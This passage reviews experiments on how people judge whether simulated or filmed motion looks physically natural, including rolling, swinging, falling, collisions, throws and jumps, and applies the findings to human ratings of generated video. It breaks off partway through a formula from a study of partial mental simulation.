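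The correct acceleration follows from two facts. Gravity pulls the ball along the slope with a force *mg* sin *θ*, and friction acts up the slope and makes the ball turn. For a solid ball that doesn't slip, the friction force needed to keep the turning in step with the rolling is ⅖*ma*. Subtracting it from the pull of gravity gives *mg* sin *θ* − ⅖*ma* = *ma*, so

*a* = (5/7) *g* sin *θ*.

The acceleration is 2.3 m/s² on a 19° slope, 4.4 m/s² at 39° and 6.1 m/s² at 60°.

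In the first experiment, 15 people watched the ball roll with one of these three accelerations and changed the tilt of the plane until the motion looked most natural. The plane's starting tilt was also 19°, 39° or 60°, and often did not match the ball's acceleration. Excluding trials in which people accepted the starting tilt, the median choices were 20°, 38° and 47°. The first two are almost exactly right, but the third is too shallow. A ball on a 47° slope should accelerate at 5.1 m/s², so the ball people matched to that slope accelerated about 18% too quickly for it.

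Individual answers varied widely around the medians. For the middle acceleration, half of the answers fell within a band 16° wide. If that band is centred on the median, the slopes at its ends would produce accelerations of about 3.5 and 5.0 m/s². A group can therefore be right on average even when one rater's answer for one clip is well off.

The answer also depended on where the plane started. These are the median slopes for all trials:

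| Ball's acceleration | Correct slope | Starting from 19° | Starting from 39° | Starting from 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 m/s² | 19° | 18.3° | 21.1° | 22.2° |
| 4.4 m/s² | 39° | 33.5° | 38.3° | 43.2° |
| 6.1 m/s² | 60° | 42.2° | 46.7° | 54.3° |

For every acceleration, a steeper starting tilt led to a steeper answer. The effect was small for the slowest ball but reached 12° for the fastest. In about 9% of trials, people accepted the starting tilt without changing it or watching again. In these trials, the accepted tilt was correct 81% of the time for the slowest ball but only 35% of the time for the middle one, where people more often accepted a slope that was too steep.

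In a second experiment, another group of 15 people, five of whom had taken part in the first, adjusted the ball's acceleration on a fixed slope. They too were fairly accurate, and their answers again depended on the starting setting. Ceccarelli and colleagues ran a third experiment in which the plane never started at the correct tilt and the computer chose each new tilt based on the viewer's earlier answers. People were generally accurate at all the slopes, so the results of the first experiment were not due only to people accepting a starting tilt that was already correct.

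This is the best evidence that a realistic scene can make people good judges of rolling, but participants had advantages that video raters lack. In the first experiment, they made an average of 23 adjustments before settling on an answer. A rater usually sees a clip once or twice and has no correct version to compare it with. The clip also serves as the rater's starting setting, and if it biases their judgment toward the motion it shows, they will be too lenient about its errors.

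The results don't overturn Bozzi's either. Every ball in the first two experiments accelerated steadily, and participants could change only its acceleration or the steepness of the slope. They never saw a ball that sped up and then kept a constant speed. Such a ball might have looked more natural, even in the virtual room.

### Swinging objects

The time a pendulum takes to swing back and forth depends on its length and on gravity. For small swings it is 2π√(*L*/*g*), or about two seconds for a pendulum one metre long. Doubling that time requires a pendulum four times as long. Pittenger (1990), in *Detection of Violations of the Law of Pendulum Motion*, asked viewers to rate pendulums whose swings were too fast, too slow or correct for their length.

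Viewers notice large errors in a pendulum's timing in either direction, but they prefer a swing that is slightly too slow to an accurate one. *Evidence of weight-based representations of gravitational motion* (Vicovaro, Noventa and colleagues, 2021) cites both Pittenger and Bozzi for the finding that the most natural-looking pendulum swings more slowly than a real one.

People also misjudge how a pendulum's speed changes within each swing. In *Implied Dynamics Biases the Visual Perception of Velocity*, La Scaleia, Zago and colleagues (2014) showed 12 people a red dot swinging along an arc and asked them to adjust its motion until the speed looked constant. Of the 21 settings, setting 5 kept the speed constant, and setting 10 made the dot move like a pendulum, stopping at each end and moving fastest in the middle.

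The median choice was 10.1, which means people judged a dot's speed to be uniform when it varied by more than 150% during each swing. They almost never picked the dot that moved at constant speed. They could easily see smaller differences, since they could tell setting 10 from its neighbours when the top speed changed by only about 6.5%.

The error depended on whether the path could belong to a swinging object. When the researchers turned the arc on its side or upside down, the median choices were 9.2 and 8.7, and people agreed less with one another. When the dot swept along the arc in one direction only, the median was 9.3, but the answers were widely scattered. The median fell to 5.8, close to the true constant speed, for a dot moving round a partly hidden circle, and was similar, at 6.0, for a dot that repeatedly crossed the screen in a straight line.

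La Scaleia and colleagues asked about constant speed rather than naturalness, and the difference matters for plausibility ratings. If a video model made a pendulum move at constant speed and then reverse abruptly, viewers would probably notice something odd, because that motion did not look uniform to the study's participants. But if a developer asked raters "Does the pendulum slow down toward the end of each swing?", many might answer no about a correct clip. For swinging motion, asking whether the clip looks natural may be safer than asking about its speed, even though the question about speed seems more objective.

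### Falling objects

A fall in a straight line should be the easiest motion to judge. In 1976, Benny Shanon showed people slow-motion film of falling balls, edited to vary their motion, and found that steady acceleration looked more natural than constant speed. Bozzi found the opposite with sliding squares. Because Shanon's film was slowed, people might judge an ordinary fall differently.

In 2002, Twardy and Bingham showed viewers clips of a bouncing ball in which gravity gradually changed. Viewers rated the motion as less natural than under normal gravity when gravity weakened, but just as natural when it grew stronger. Vicovaro and colleagues caution that viewers may have judged the height of the bounces instead of the fall, but the result is still a useful example of an error that people notice in only one direction.

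Mass and size also change what people expect. Bozzi found that a large square looked most natural when it slid faster than a small one. Viewers may have thought the large square was heavier, or they may have chosen speeds that looked equal to them, because large objects appear to move more slowly than small ones at the same speed.

To avoid this problem, Vicovaro and colleagues (2019) varied the material and kept the size the same. Thirty students who had not studied physics at university first held two real balls 6.5 cm across, a polystyrene one weighing 5 g and a wooden one weighing 55 g. They then watched life-size images of the balls, projected on a wall, fall from 2.2 m above the floor, and rated each fall from 0 to 100. The ball fell either at constant speed or with an acceleration between 0.5*g* and 2.1*g*.

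In air, the wooden ball does fall slightly faster. The researchers estimated effective accelerations of 0.988*g* for the wood and 0.873*g* for the polystyrene, which puts the wooden ball about four hundredths of a second ahead over 2.2 m. The students behaved as though the difference were much larger. They preferred slow falls for the polystyrene ball and fast ones for the wooden ball, and they rated the wooden ball about as highly at 2.1*g* as at the nearly correct 0.9*g*.

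Steady acceleration scored only a little better than constant speed, averaging 56 against 51. The students could probably see the difference, since the accelerating balls changed speed by more than people usually need to notice. Vicovaro and colleagues concluded that the students paid more attention to whether the overall speed suited the material than to the acceleration. This is a problem for the simplest form of the one-quantity rule, under which only the motion of the ball's centre should matter here, because viewers also considered the ball's weight.

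The same students also did a task that did not ask about naturalness. The ball vanished partway down, and they pressed a key when they thought it had reached the floor. On average, they pressed 29 milliseconds earlier for the wooden ball, a much smaller effect than one would expect from the ratings. Asking people to judge whether a fall is natural may encourage them to apply their beliefs about heavy objects.

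In the 2021 study, another 30 students adjusted a falling ball themselves until it looked right. The balls were slightly smaller, 5 cm across, and air resistance should have made the wooden one only 7.6% faster on average. Apparent weight again strongly affected the results. The students also compared falls that included air resistance with falls in a vacuum, and their judgments did not take the air into account. The preference for fast wooden balls is therefore unlikely to come from an accurate sense of how air slows light objects.

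The slowest acceleration in the 2019 experiment, 0.5*g*, is almost equal to the average acceleration of dropped objects in video from NVIDIA's Cosmos 2.5 (4.8 m/s²). Students rated the wooden ball as clearly less natural at 0.5*g* than at 0.9*g*. For the polystyrene ball, they showed no reliable preference and, if anything, leaned toward the slower fall. Viewers might therefore notice this error when a world model generates a falling hammer but miss it when the object is a foam cup. Training on their ratings might correct gravity only for objects that look heavy.

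## How large an error must be before people notice it

A viewer who objects when a hammer falls at half its proper acceleration may still accept one that falls at 90% of it. To know what a plausibility rating can reveal, a developer needs to know how large an error must be before people object. Researchers measure this threshold by changing one feature of a motion by different amounts. Much of this work comes from computer graphics, because game developers and animators often simplify or alter the physics and want to know how much they can change before anyone notices.

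### How a staircase finds a threshold

*Evaluating the visual fidelity of physically based animations* (O'Sullivan, Dingliana and colleagues, 2003) measured tolerance for faulty collisions with a standard technique called the staircase method. Suppose the fault is a delay between one ball hitting another and the second ball starting to move. The viewer first sees a collision with no delay and answers "natural" or "distorted". The computer lengthens the delay by one step after every "natural" and shortens it by one step after every "distorted", so the delay rises and falls around the length at which the viewer starts to object.

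Each change of direction is a reversal. With steps of 20 milliseconds, the reversals might come at 80, 40, 80, 60, 80, 40, 60 and 40 ms. The staircase ends at the eighth reversal, and the threshold is the average of the last four, here 55 ms.

A second staircase starts with an obvious error and works downwards. If the viewer answers consistently, both staircases end at about the same value. The computer runs several staircases at once and switches between them at random, so the viewer can't guess whether the next clip will be better or worse.

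The result is a 50% threshold, the size of error that the viewer accepts half the time. Smaller errors still draw some objections and larger ones still get past some viewers. O’Sullivan and colleagues turned each threshold into a bell-shaped curve. If the threshold is *X*, the chance that a viewer accepts an error of size *x* is

*p* = 2^(−(*x*/*X*)²).

On this curve, people miss an error of half the threshold 84% of the time and an error of twice the threshold 6% of the time.

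The curve assumes that viewers always accept a correct clip, but they sometimes reject one. Like a hit rate, the threshold also depends on how readily a person objects to a clip.

A threshold describes one person's single answer, so an error below it can still be detected if enough people rate the clip. If people flag a slightly faulty clip 20% of the time and a correct one 10% of the time, one answer is very weak evidence, but a study with about 200 ratings of each clip would detect the difference roughly 80% of the time.

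### Collisions

Kaiser and Proffitt (1987), in *Observers’ sensitivity to dynamic anomalies in collisions*, showed people a moving disc hitting a stationary one and altered what happened next. They concluded that people are competent judges of collisions, with or without friction, even though people don't grow up around frictionless objects. O’Sullivan and colleagues, including Kaiser, repeated the experiments with larger, three-dimensional balls. Each set had fourteen or fifteen participants, who knew that the balls had equal mass and that they should imagine the scene in outer space, without gravity or friction.

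When a ball hits a stationary ball of equal mass off-centre and the collision loses no energy, the two balls separate at a right angle. If **u** is the first ball's velocity before the collision and **a** and **b** are the two balls' velocities afterwards, conservation of momentum gives **u** = **a** + **b**, and conservation of energy gives *u*² = *a*² + *b*². Squaring the first equation gives *u*² = *a*² + *b*² + 2**a**·**b**, so **a**·**b** must be zero, which means the two velocities are perpendicular.

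Viewers accepted larger errors when this angle was too wide than when it was too narrow. Kaiser and Proffitt had not found that difference, but they had found that viewers were lenient when the struck disc veered too far downwards, and they attributed this to an expectation of gravity. In their experiment, however, the moving disc always struck from above, so a disc that veered too far down also veered too far from the original line of motion. When O’Sullivan and colleagues added hits from below, viewers became lenient about upward errors, which gravity can't explain.

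Viewers were also more willing to accept balls that left the collision too fast than too slowly, although the statistical evidence for this was borderline. Both biases favour the less realistic error. Real collisions always lose a little energy, which makes the angle between equal balls slightly less than 90°. If momentum is conserved, the angle can exceed 90° only when the balls gain energy. Raters would therefore probably prefer a world model whose collisions add speed to one whose collisions remove it, even if both were equally wrong.

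These tolerances depend on the display. Viewers in O'Sullivan and colleagues' experiment accepted angular errors almost twice as large as viewers in Kaiser and Proffitt's did, possibly because they saw bigger balls that looked solid. A developer can't use an angle from either experiment as a general limit.

To test judgments of spin, the researchers replaced the stationary ball with a block or with an object shaped like an L, a T or a plus sign. An off-centre hit set the object turning, and viewers judged whether it turned at the right rate. They tolerated larger errors in spin than in straight-line speed, and strongly preferred too much spin to too little. They also complained more about the difficulty of this task than about that of any other.

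An altered spin rate could be correct if the struck object had a different density, which the picture does not show. The researchers told viewers to assume that both objects were made of the same material, but people rating generated video are not told this. Raters may therefore accept an altered spin rate partly because they miss the error and partly because they cannot see the density. Hidden density cannot explain missed errors with the two equal-looking balls, because no combination of masses would make the altered collisions possible.

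In other clips, the struck ball moved off before the first ball reached it. Kaiser and Proffitt's viewers did not tolerate this. O'Sullivan and colleagues' viewers accepted some small gaps. They accepted far larger ones when the camera looked almost along the line between the balls, so that the nearer ball hid the gap.

When the second ball started late, viewers accepted delays of 60 ms on average. At 24 frames a second, one frame lasts 42 ms. By the curve above, people would accept a one-frame delay 72% of the time and a two-frame delay 26% of the time, so a world model has to get the moment of impact right almost to the frame. People are far stricter about this timing than about the balls' speeds after impact.

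Tolerance for delay probably also depends on the first ball's speed. O'Sullivan and colleagues reported no significant effect of speed, but 14 of their 15 viewers accepted longer delays with the slower ball. If speed made no difference, a split that uneven would happen about once in a thousand experiments.

### Looking elsewhere

Viewers were much less sensitive to errors in the path of the striking ball than in the path of the struck ball. O'Sullivan and colleagues suspected that people were watching the struck ball and ignoring the other one. They did not track eye movements, so this is a guess, but it fits earlier work. In 2001, O'Sullivan and Dingliana found that people were less likely to notice a faulty collision when it happened away from where they were looking. Adding more objects that looked the same also made the faulty collision harder to spot. A random spin could hide a faulty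 collision too, and sometimes looked more plausible than the correct response.

The 2003 paper includes a simple formula for crowded scenes, in which a viewer has a 1/*D* chance of watching the object with the error when *D* objects are moving. If people accept a certain error 30% of the time when they watch the object and 80% of the time when they don't, they would accept it 55% of the time with two moving objects and 75% with ten. The formula is too simple, since people don't choose what to watch at random. For example, a developer who wants raters to check a robot's gripper could tell them to watch it.

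In *Obscuring Length Changes During Animated Motion*, Harrison, Rensink and van de Panne measured the effect of attention more directly. They showed people a simple two-part arm, seen from above, whose hand moved in a circle while the arm changed length. Viewers had to say which of two clips contained a change, or whether the arm had grown or shrunk. Guessing is right half the time, so the threshold is the size of change that viewers judged correctly in 75% or 80% of trials. A viewer's general readiness to object has little effect on the results of this kind of test.

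| What the viewer was doing | Change in length needed |
|---|---|
| Watching the arm, with similar changes grouped together | 2.7% |
| Watching the arm, with different changes mixed at random | 5.6% |
| Counting the hand's changes of direction while the arm slowly grew | 6.9% |
| Counting the hand's changes of direction while the arm slowly shrank | 19.7% |
| Counting another object's changes of direction while the arm slowly grew | 17.6% |
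| Counting another object's changes of direction while the arm slowly shrank | 23.3% |

The 2.7% threshold is about the same as when people compare two still lines on paper, so movement alone did not make the change harder to notice. The threshold roughly doubled when viewers could not predict the change. A competing task raised it much further, even when the viewer was looking at the same arm. Harrison and colleagues again found the gap between growing and shrinking when they tested another 34 people.

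Slow changes were also harder to see than fast ones. When people were attending to another object, the threshold for noticing a change rose steadily as its duration increased from a twentieth of a second to four seconds. This is a problem for rating generated video, where objects can drift in size over a whole clip. Raters will probably notice a cup that jumps from one size to another, but they may miss one that shrinks by a tenth while a hand reaches for it.

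### Throws by people and by ramps

An animator who has recorded one throw may want to reuse it for a longer or shorter one. Vicovaro, Hoyet and colleagues, in *Perceptual Evaluation of Motion Editing for Realistic Throwing Animations*, recorded a man throwing a tennis ball five metres, transferred his movements to a virtual character and changed only the speed at which the ball left the hand. Fifteen people judged whether the ball's flight matched the throw. Another 15 saw the same flights, but with the ball rolling off a wooden ramp instead. These are the average changes in speed that people accepted half the time:

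| Throw | Person, ball too slow | Person, ball too fast | Ramp, ball too slow | Ramp, ball too fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overarm | 25.8% | 47.9% | 34.7% | 24.8% |
| Underarm | 14.0% | 48.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% |

("Overarm" and "underarm" for the ramp mean that the ball left it at the same speed and angle as in the human throw.)

When a person threw the ball, viewers accepted large increases in speed but only small decreases. With the ramp, they did the reverse. The ball's path was the same in both cases, so a developer can't use the path alone to work out how much error people will tolerate.

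A 48% increase in speed sends the underarm throw more than twice as far, so it is surprising that viewers miss it. Some of these misses may be reasonable, because a tennis ball is light and much of its speed comes from wrist and finger movements that viewers could barely see. If the clip doesn't show the flick of the wrist, a faster ball is possible, and the viewer is right to accept it. Other researchers have found that people predict distances well for heavier objects, where the effort is visible in the whole arm.

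But Vicovaro and colleagues found signs that viewers weren't comparing the arm with the ball. In a second experiment, they sped up or slowed down the thrower's movements to match the ball, and the thresholds hardly changed. They suggested that people judge whether the ball lands at a reasonable distance for that kind of throw, and that short underarm throws look wrong because people rarely throw that way. In a third experiment, they kept the ball's speed the same and raised the angle of release. Viewers then accepted an underarm throw that landed 48.5% short half the time. When only the speed changed, that threshold was 24% short.

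The explanation for the ramp is weaker. Vicovaro and colleagues pointed to evidence that people expect gravity to be stronger than it is, which would make a ball that drops early look acceptable. They also had to assume that habits learned from throwing override this expectation when a person throws the ball, which is possible but was not tested in the experiment.

Individual thresholds varied widely around these averages. For the overarm throw with a ball that was too fast, the standard error across 15 people was 5.3 percentage points, which implies that individual thresholds had a standard deviation of about 20 points. Some viewers would object to a 30% increase, while others would accept 65%. All the raters on a panel of three could easily be lenient.

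Reitsma and Pollard (2003), in *Perceptual Metrics for Character Animation*, added errors to recorded human jumps and found that people noticed added acceleration more easily than added deceleration, and errors in horizontal speed more easily than errors in vertical speed. So viewers tolerate extra speed in a struck or thrown ball, but not in a ball leaving a ramp or a person in mid-air.

The type of character also matters. In *Effect of Character Animacy and Preparatory Motion on Perceptual Magnitude of Errors*, Reitsma, Andrews and Pollard (2008) applied the same faulty flights to three kinds of character. People responded to larger and smaller errors in a similar way for all three, but were more sensitive to some errors on the most human-like one. Seeing the movements before take-off may have helped viewers detect errors, although the researchers found no evidence that viewers were noticing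 a mismatch between those movements and the flight.

### Jumps and bouncing balls

Viewers can use a jump to check gravity, because gravity determines how long a jump of a given height lasts. Someone in the air for a time *t* rises for half of it, so the height is *h* = ½*g*(*t*/2)² = *gt*²/8. A 30 cm jump lasts about half a second. A 60 cm jump should last about 0.7 seconds, because doubling the height multiplies the time by √2.

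Yokosaka, Ujitoko and Kawabe (2024), in *Computational account for the naturalness perception of others’ jumping motion*, changed the height and duration of recorded jumps separately, each to between half and twice its real value. Online, 32 people rated how natural the speed looked in the 81 resulting versions. They saw the jumper only as moving dots, and did not see the crouch before the jump or the landing after it.

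People gave high ratings to the real jump and to higher and lower jumps whose timing fitted Earth's gravity. If the height changes by a factor *H* and the duration by a factor *T*, the clip shows a jump under gravity of *gH*/*T*². The researchers measured each version's error as the difference between log *T* and log √*H*, which is half the logarithm of the ratio between this gravity and the real one. Average ratings fell as the error grew, with a correlation of −0.90. A second model, based on how the jumper's speed changes, fitted best when the researchers set its gravity close to the real value.

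The ratings also depended on the direction of the error. A jump of twice the normal height in half the normal time implies eight times normal gravity, and a jump of half the height in twice the time implies an eighth of it. These errors are equally large as ratios, but people found the fast jump less natural than the slow one.

These ratings are good evidence that people can judge gravity from a human body, but they don't show how people do it. Yokosaka and colleagues altered the clips in a way that would lead a viewer who followed the jumper's speed throughout to give the same ratings as one who only noticed when the jump ended. The average ratings fall as the error in gravity grows, but they don't show how large the error must be before people would call a jump impossible.

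The 2025 press release from the researchers' company, NTT, *Discovery of Differences in the Brain's Perception of "Naturalness" in Human Jumping*, contrasts the result with findings on bouncing balls, which often look natural under gravity weaker than the Earth's. NTT suggests that people use different mental models for bodies and simple objects. But the experiment included no balls, so the contrast relies on earlier studies with different displays and questions.

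In *The psychophysics of bouncing* (Vicovaro, Brunello and Parovel, 2023), thirty students watched a black disc fall 8.5 cm down a screen and bounce, and classified the motion as a physical bounce, the movement of a living thing or something else. They called it a physical bounce only 26% of the time when the disc accelerated at 9.8 m/s², compared with 45% at a quarter of that acceleration and 52% at a sixteenth.

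These numbers depend on how large the viewer imagines the scene to be, so they don't necessarily show a strong preference for the wrong gravity. A one-centimetre disc falls 8.5 cm in 0.13 seconds under normal gravity, which is barely long enough to see. But if the viewer takes the disc for a ball 16 cm across falling from 1.4 metres, the correct fall takes 0.53 seconds. The disc took that long at a sixteenth of normal gravity, so its motion would be right for the imagined ball.

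An experiment with a fixed scale supports this reading. In *Visuomotor Interactions and Perceptual Judgments in Virtual Reality*, 16 people watched a ball roll down a slope and drop off the end, tried to intercept it and then judged whether its motion had looked natural. When the ball obeyed Earth's gravity throughout, they typically judged it natural 83.3% of the time. In the four versions with altered gravity, the figures ranged from 26.8% to 66.7%. The preference for weak gravity may therefore be due more to the use of plain discs on blank screens than to how people expect balls to move. A generated clip of a ball in a furnished room should be closer to the virtual-reality experiment.

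### Films played at the wrong speed

Changing the playback speed is a convenient way to test whether people notice incorrect gravity in real footage, because nothing else in the picture changes. In *Perceiving Natural Speed in Natural Movies*, Kobayashi and Motoyoshi (2019) showed ten people excerpts of about one second from 22 films of everyday events. Viewers adjusted the speed themselves to find the fastest and slowest versions that still looked natural.

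For most of the films, viewers accepted speeds from about half to about twice the original. The range was clearly narrower for nine films of human movement or falling objects, such as juggling, tennis, a somersault and people walking.

Playing a clip at the wrong speed causes a larger error in acceleration than in velocity. If the clip plays at *k* times its proper speed, an object that should be at position *x*(*t*) at time *t* appears at *x*(*kt*) instead. Differentiating *x*(*kt*) once and then again shows that the object's velocity is multiplied by *k* and its acceleration by *k*².

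| Playback speed | Apparent speeds | Apparent accelerations | Apparent gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | × 0.5 | × 0.25 | 2.5 m/s² |
| 70% | × 0.7 | × 0.49 | 4.8 m/s² |
| Normal | × 1 | × 1 | 9.8 m/s² |
| Double | × 2 | × 4 | 39 m/s² |

A viewer who accepts any playback speed from half to double accepts up to a fourfold error in acceleration in either direction. Force is proportional to acceleration, so a robot that learned from a double-speed clip would overestimate the force needed for the same movements by a factor of four. The weak gravity in Cosmos 2.5's clips matches the 70% row, well inside the range viewers accepted for most scenes.

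The evidence that viewers are less tolerant of speed errors in films of falling objects is weaker than it looks. Judging by their titles, nearly all of the nine films showed people. Viewers may have noticed the person's speed rather than the ball's, so they might tolerate larger errors in a film of a ball falling by itself. They did tolerate larger errors in films of fountains, even though falling water accelerates just as a falling ball does.

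Kobayashi and Motoyoshi suggested that viewers explain away the wrong speed in such scenes. A slow fountain could be a thicker liquid, and trees that wave quickly could be in a stronger wind. This is sensible for the trees, because the clip doesn't show how strong the wind is. The explanation for the fountain is partly wrong, because a liquid's thickness doesn't change how fast its drops fall through the air.

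### From short clips to long ones

Nearly all of these thresholds come from clips of a few seconds, shown to people who knew what kind of error to look for and had seen dozens of examples. Someone rating a generated video may not know whether the fault will be in a shadow, a hand or a bounce. In the arm experiment, making the change less predictable doubled the threshold, and giving viewers another task raised it several times. So for errors of the same kind, the laboratory thresholds are better read as what a rater can detect under good conditions.

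People sometimes notice errors more easily in longer clips. In the bouncing experiment, the researchers varied how much speed the disc kept at each bounce. A real ball always loses some. When students saw one bounce at the lowest gravity, most of them called it physical even if the disc left the ground 1.75 times as fast as it had arrived, which would take it to about three times its starting height. When they saw three bounces, they switched from "physical" to "living" close to the point where the disc began to gain speed instead of losing it. Repeated bounces let them compare heights, and a disc that goes higher each time is hard to mistake for a ball. Cutting generated videos into very short clips would save raters' time, but could hide errors that only become obvious through repetition.

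A longer clip also has more chances to go wrong. If it contains ten errors, each half the size of its threshold, and a viewer judges each one independently with full attention, the viewer has a 0.84 chance of accepting each error and about an 18% chance of accepting all ten. Real raters can't attend to everything, and O'Sullivan and colleagues warned that nobody knew how different errors combine, so the true chance of accepting them all could be much higher.

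Anyone who combines many moments into one score must also decide how much weight to give the worst one. O'Sullivan and colleagues applied their curves to two simulated scenes in which they had nudged bouncing balls towards chosen landing spots. The average chance that a viewer would accept each change of direction was 89% in the first scene and 88% in the second. But the worst change had only a 2% chance of being accepted in the first scene, compared with 35% in the second. A developer who compared the averages would rate the scenes about equally, although almost anyone watching the ball when it made that worst change would reject the first scene.

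## Why people judge motion as they do

Developers can't measure a threshold for every scene a world model might generate, so they need a theory of how people judge motion to guess how raters will respond to an untested error. Psychologists disagree about which theory is right. Some think people run a rough mental simulation of the scene, using approximately correct physics. Others think people rely on rules of thumb that use one visible feature at a time, such as which of two balls is moving faster.

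### Rough simulation

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed that people predict events with something like the physics engine of a video game. A game engine starts from the objects' positions, works out where forces and contacts will move them over the next instant, and repeats. People can't see exactly where everything is, so the mental version would run several times from slightly different starting positions, and the person's answer would depend on the results.

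To test this, the researchers showed 13 people 60 towers of ten blocks and asked how likely each tower was to fall. A computer model simulated the same towers. In each run, it shifted the blocks at random, typically by about 20% of a block's shorter side, and added a random push about as strong as a light tap. People's average ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the model's predictions. Without the random shifts and pushes, the correlation was only 0.64.

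The noise matters, for example, in the case of one tower that stands only because its blocks happen to balance. Most small changes would bring it down, so it collapses in nearly every noisy run, and people rated it among the least stable. If a world model correctly showed it standing, raters would probably mark the clip down. They might prefer a clip in which it fell, which would be a preferred error.

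With few changes, the same model also predicted which way towers would fall, how people's answers changed when some blocks were ten times heavier, and which blocks people expected to fall off a bumped table. Combinations of geometric features, such as the blocks' heights and positions, predicted the answers less well. The model's range is the best argument for simulation, because simple rules would need adjusting for each new question. But *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* points out that rules could be just as flexible if they covered physical behaviour common to many scenes.

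Battaglia and colleagues estimated from the variation in people's answers that each judgment relied on about three to seven simulations. Suppose a tower falls in 70% of simulations, and a rater runs five and goes with the majority. The rater will answer "falls" 84% of the time and "stands" 16%. Averaging many raters' answers removes this variation, but it can't correct a mistake they all share, such as the one about the balanced tower.

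Uncertainty about the starting positions may not be enough to explain people's predictions. In *Sources of uncertainty in intuitive physics*, participants predicted the path of an object that moved out of sight and bounced. To match their answers, the researchers had to model both randomness in the motion itself and an expectation about where objects tend to end up.

### How correct physics can give a biased answer

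Sanborn, Mansinghka and Griffiths (2013), in *Reconciling Intuitive Physics and Newtonian Mechanics for Colliding Objects*, applied similar reasoning to collisions and called their model "noisy Newton". If two balls collide head-on, with velocities *u*₁ and *u*₂ before the collision and *v*₁ and *v*₂ after it, conservation of momentum gives

*m*₁(*u*₁ − *v*₁) = *m*₂(*v*₂ − *u*₂).

When two balls collide, the heavier one changes velocity less. Someone who measured both balls' velocities exactly before and after the collision could always identify it. But people tend to think that the ball that was moving faster beforehand is heavier, even when it is somewhat lighter.

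Suppose a ball moving at 3.18 cm/s hits an identical stationary ball and stops, and the second ball moves off at the same speed. A viewer sees these speeds imprecisely and, in the model, expects slow speeds to be more common than fast ones, so their best estimates are a little lower than the speeds they see.

This expectation lowers estimates of the motion before the collision more than estimates of the motion after it. If the first ball arrives at speed *u*, the two velocities add up to *u* before the collision. After a collision that loses no energy, they could add up to anything from −*u* (a very light ball bouncing off a very heavy one) to 3*u* (a very heavy ball hitting a very light one). A viewer who doesn't know the masses must allow for this wider range, so a high total is less surprising after the collision.

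The viewer might then estimate that the first ball arrived at 2.6 cm/s and continued at 0.1 cm/s, and that the second left at 2.7 cm/s. The first ball seems to have lost 2.5 cm/s and the second to have gained 2.7 cm/s, so the first seems 8% heavier. The model's assumption that light objects are more common than heavy ones applies equally to both balls, so the bias comes from the expectation about speeds.

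Sanborn and colleagues measured the bias by repeating a 1982 experiment by Todd and Warren, in which a moving ball hits a stationary one. When the balls separated at half their approach speed, people judged them equally heavy if the moving ball had only 59% of the stationary ball's mass. When the collision lost no energy, the figure was 91%, and the difference from 100% could be due to chance. Raters might therefore accept a clip in which a light toy car pushes a heavy one along too easily, particularly if the cars barely bounce apart.

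### Rules of thumb

Gilden (1991), in *On the Origins of Dynamical Awareness*, argued that people don't use momentum at all, only the two shortcuts that he and Proffitt had identified in 1989. People assume that the lighter ball is the one that bounces back, or the one that moves faster after a collision. When these shortcuts disagreed, the people in their experiments split over which ball was heavier, but each person said that one ball was much heavier than the other. A panel of raters could likewise split evenly over a clip that no rater found borderline.

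Gilden and Proffitt also varied how far off-centre the balls hit, which changed the balls' speeds after the collision but not their masses. When neither ball bounced back, people's estimates of the mass ratio followed the ratio of those speeds.

Sanborn and colleagues compared noisy Newton with the rules on their own data, and noisy Newton fitted better. The clearest difference came from collisions with almost no bounce, where people called the moving ball heavier more often as its mass increased. The rules predicted no such increase.

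Experiments that hid the balls' approach gave conflicting results. Runeson and Vedeler found in 1993 that hiding it strengthened the bias toward the faster ball, as noisy Newton predicts. But Gilden reported that, in collisions people could judge reliably, hiding the approach improved their accuracy. That result favours rules that use only what happens after impact. The experiments used different collisions, which may explain the disagreement.

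Even if a model based on Newton's laws fit people's judgments perfectly, that would not prove that people know those laws. Sanborn and colleagues also simulated viewers who had no equations and compared each new collision with 50 remembered ones. The simulated viewers' answers were very similar to the full model's. Raters could therefore judge familiar collisions well without having any general knowledge to apply to unfamiliar ones.

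The evidence that people use rules is stronger for falling objects. In the 2021 study where people adjusted falling balls until they looked right, Vicovaro and colleagues also asked participants to estimate a ball's position at different times during its fall. The ball's apparent weight affected these estimates too. The researchers concluded that people follow a rule that heavy objects fall much faster than light ones.

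An impetus belief can also work as a rule of thumb. Someone who pushes a cup across a table can predict fairly well that it will slide a short way and stop, and that a harder push will send it further. A full calculation would need the cup's mass and the table's friction. Imagining a push that gradually wears off gives much the same answer using only one quantity. The rule fails when nothing slows the object, or when people extend it to a ball leaving a curved tube.

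Memory experiments provide some evidence for this rule. When a moving object vanishes, people usually remember it as slightly further along its path than it was, an effect called representational momentum. Freyd and Jones found in 1994 that this forward shift was larger when a ball kept curving after it left a spiral tube than when it went straight, which suggests people expected the curve. In 2001, Hubbard and colleagues found a smaller shift for an object set moving by a collision than for one that moved without being struck, as if people expected the struck object to run out of impetus.

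The result for struck objects also fits simulation, because friction slows most things that people knock across a surface. The spiral tube is harder for simulation to explain, since a Newtonian simulation would send the ball straight. But most adults reject the curved path when they see it animated. The process that shifts a remembered position may therefore differ from the one behind a plausibility rating, and researchers can't safely use one to predict the other.

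### When two events seem likelier than one

Simulation theories rule out the mistake of judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. If a person runs ten simulations and a ball lands on the grass in four of them, there can be at most four in which something hits the ball and it then lands on the grass.

*Broken Physics* (Ludwin-Peery et al., 2020) found that people often break this rule, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. Sixty people watched clips lasting about 0.7 seconds in which a pink sphere dropped toward a hole in some grass while a cannonball flew toward the sphere. They estimated the chance that the sphere would end up on the grass. At another point, they saw the same scene and estimated the chance that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass.

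The average answers were 37.4% for the single event and 44.7% for the combination, and 72% of participants rated the combination higher on average. Running only a few simulations can't explain this, because it would make people's answers less consistent but wouldn't push the combined estimate above the single one on average. Two further experiments, with 180 and 100 people, tested other explanations and extended the result to different scenes. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* found the mistake in some new tasks but not others.

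Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, replied that people simulate only the objects that seem relevant to the question. A question about the sphere doesn't mention the cannonball, so people sometimes leave the cannonball out. If *h* is the chance of a hit, *q* the chance that the sphere lands on the grass after a hit, *n* the chance that it does so without one, and *s* the chance that the person includes the cannonball, then their estimate for the grass is

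*n* + *sh*(*q* − *n*).

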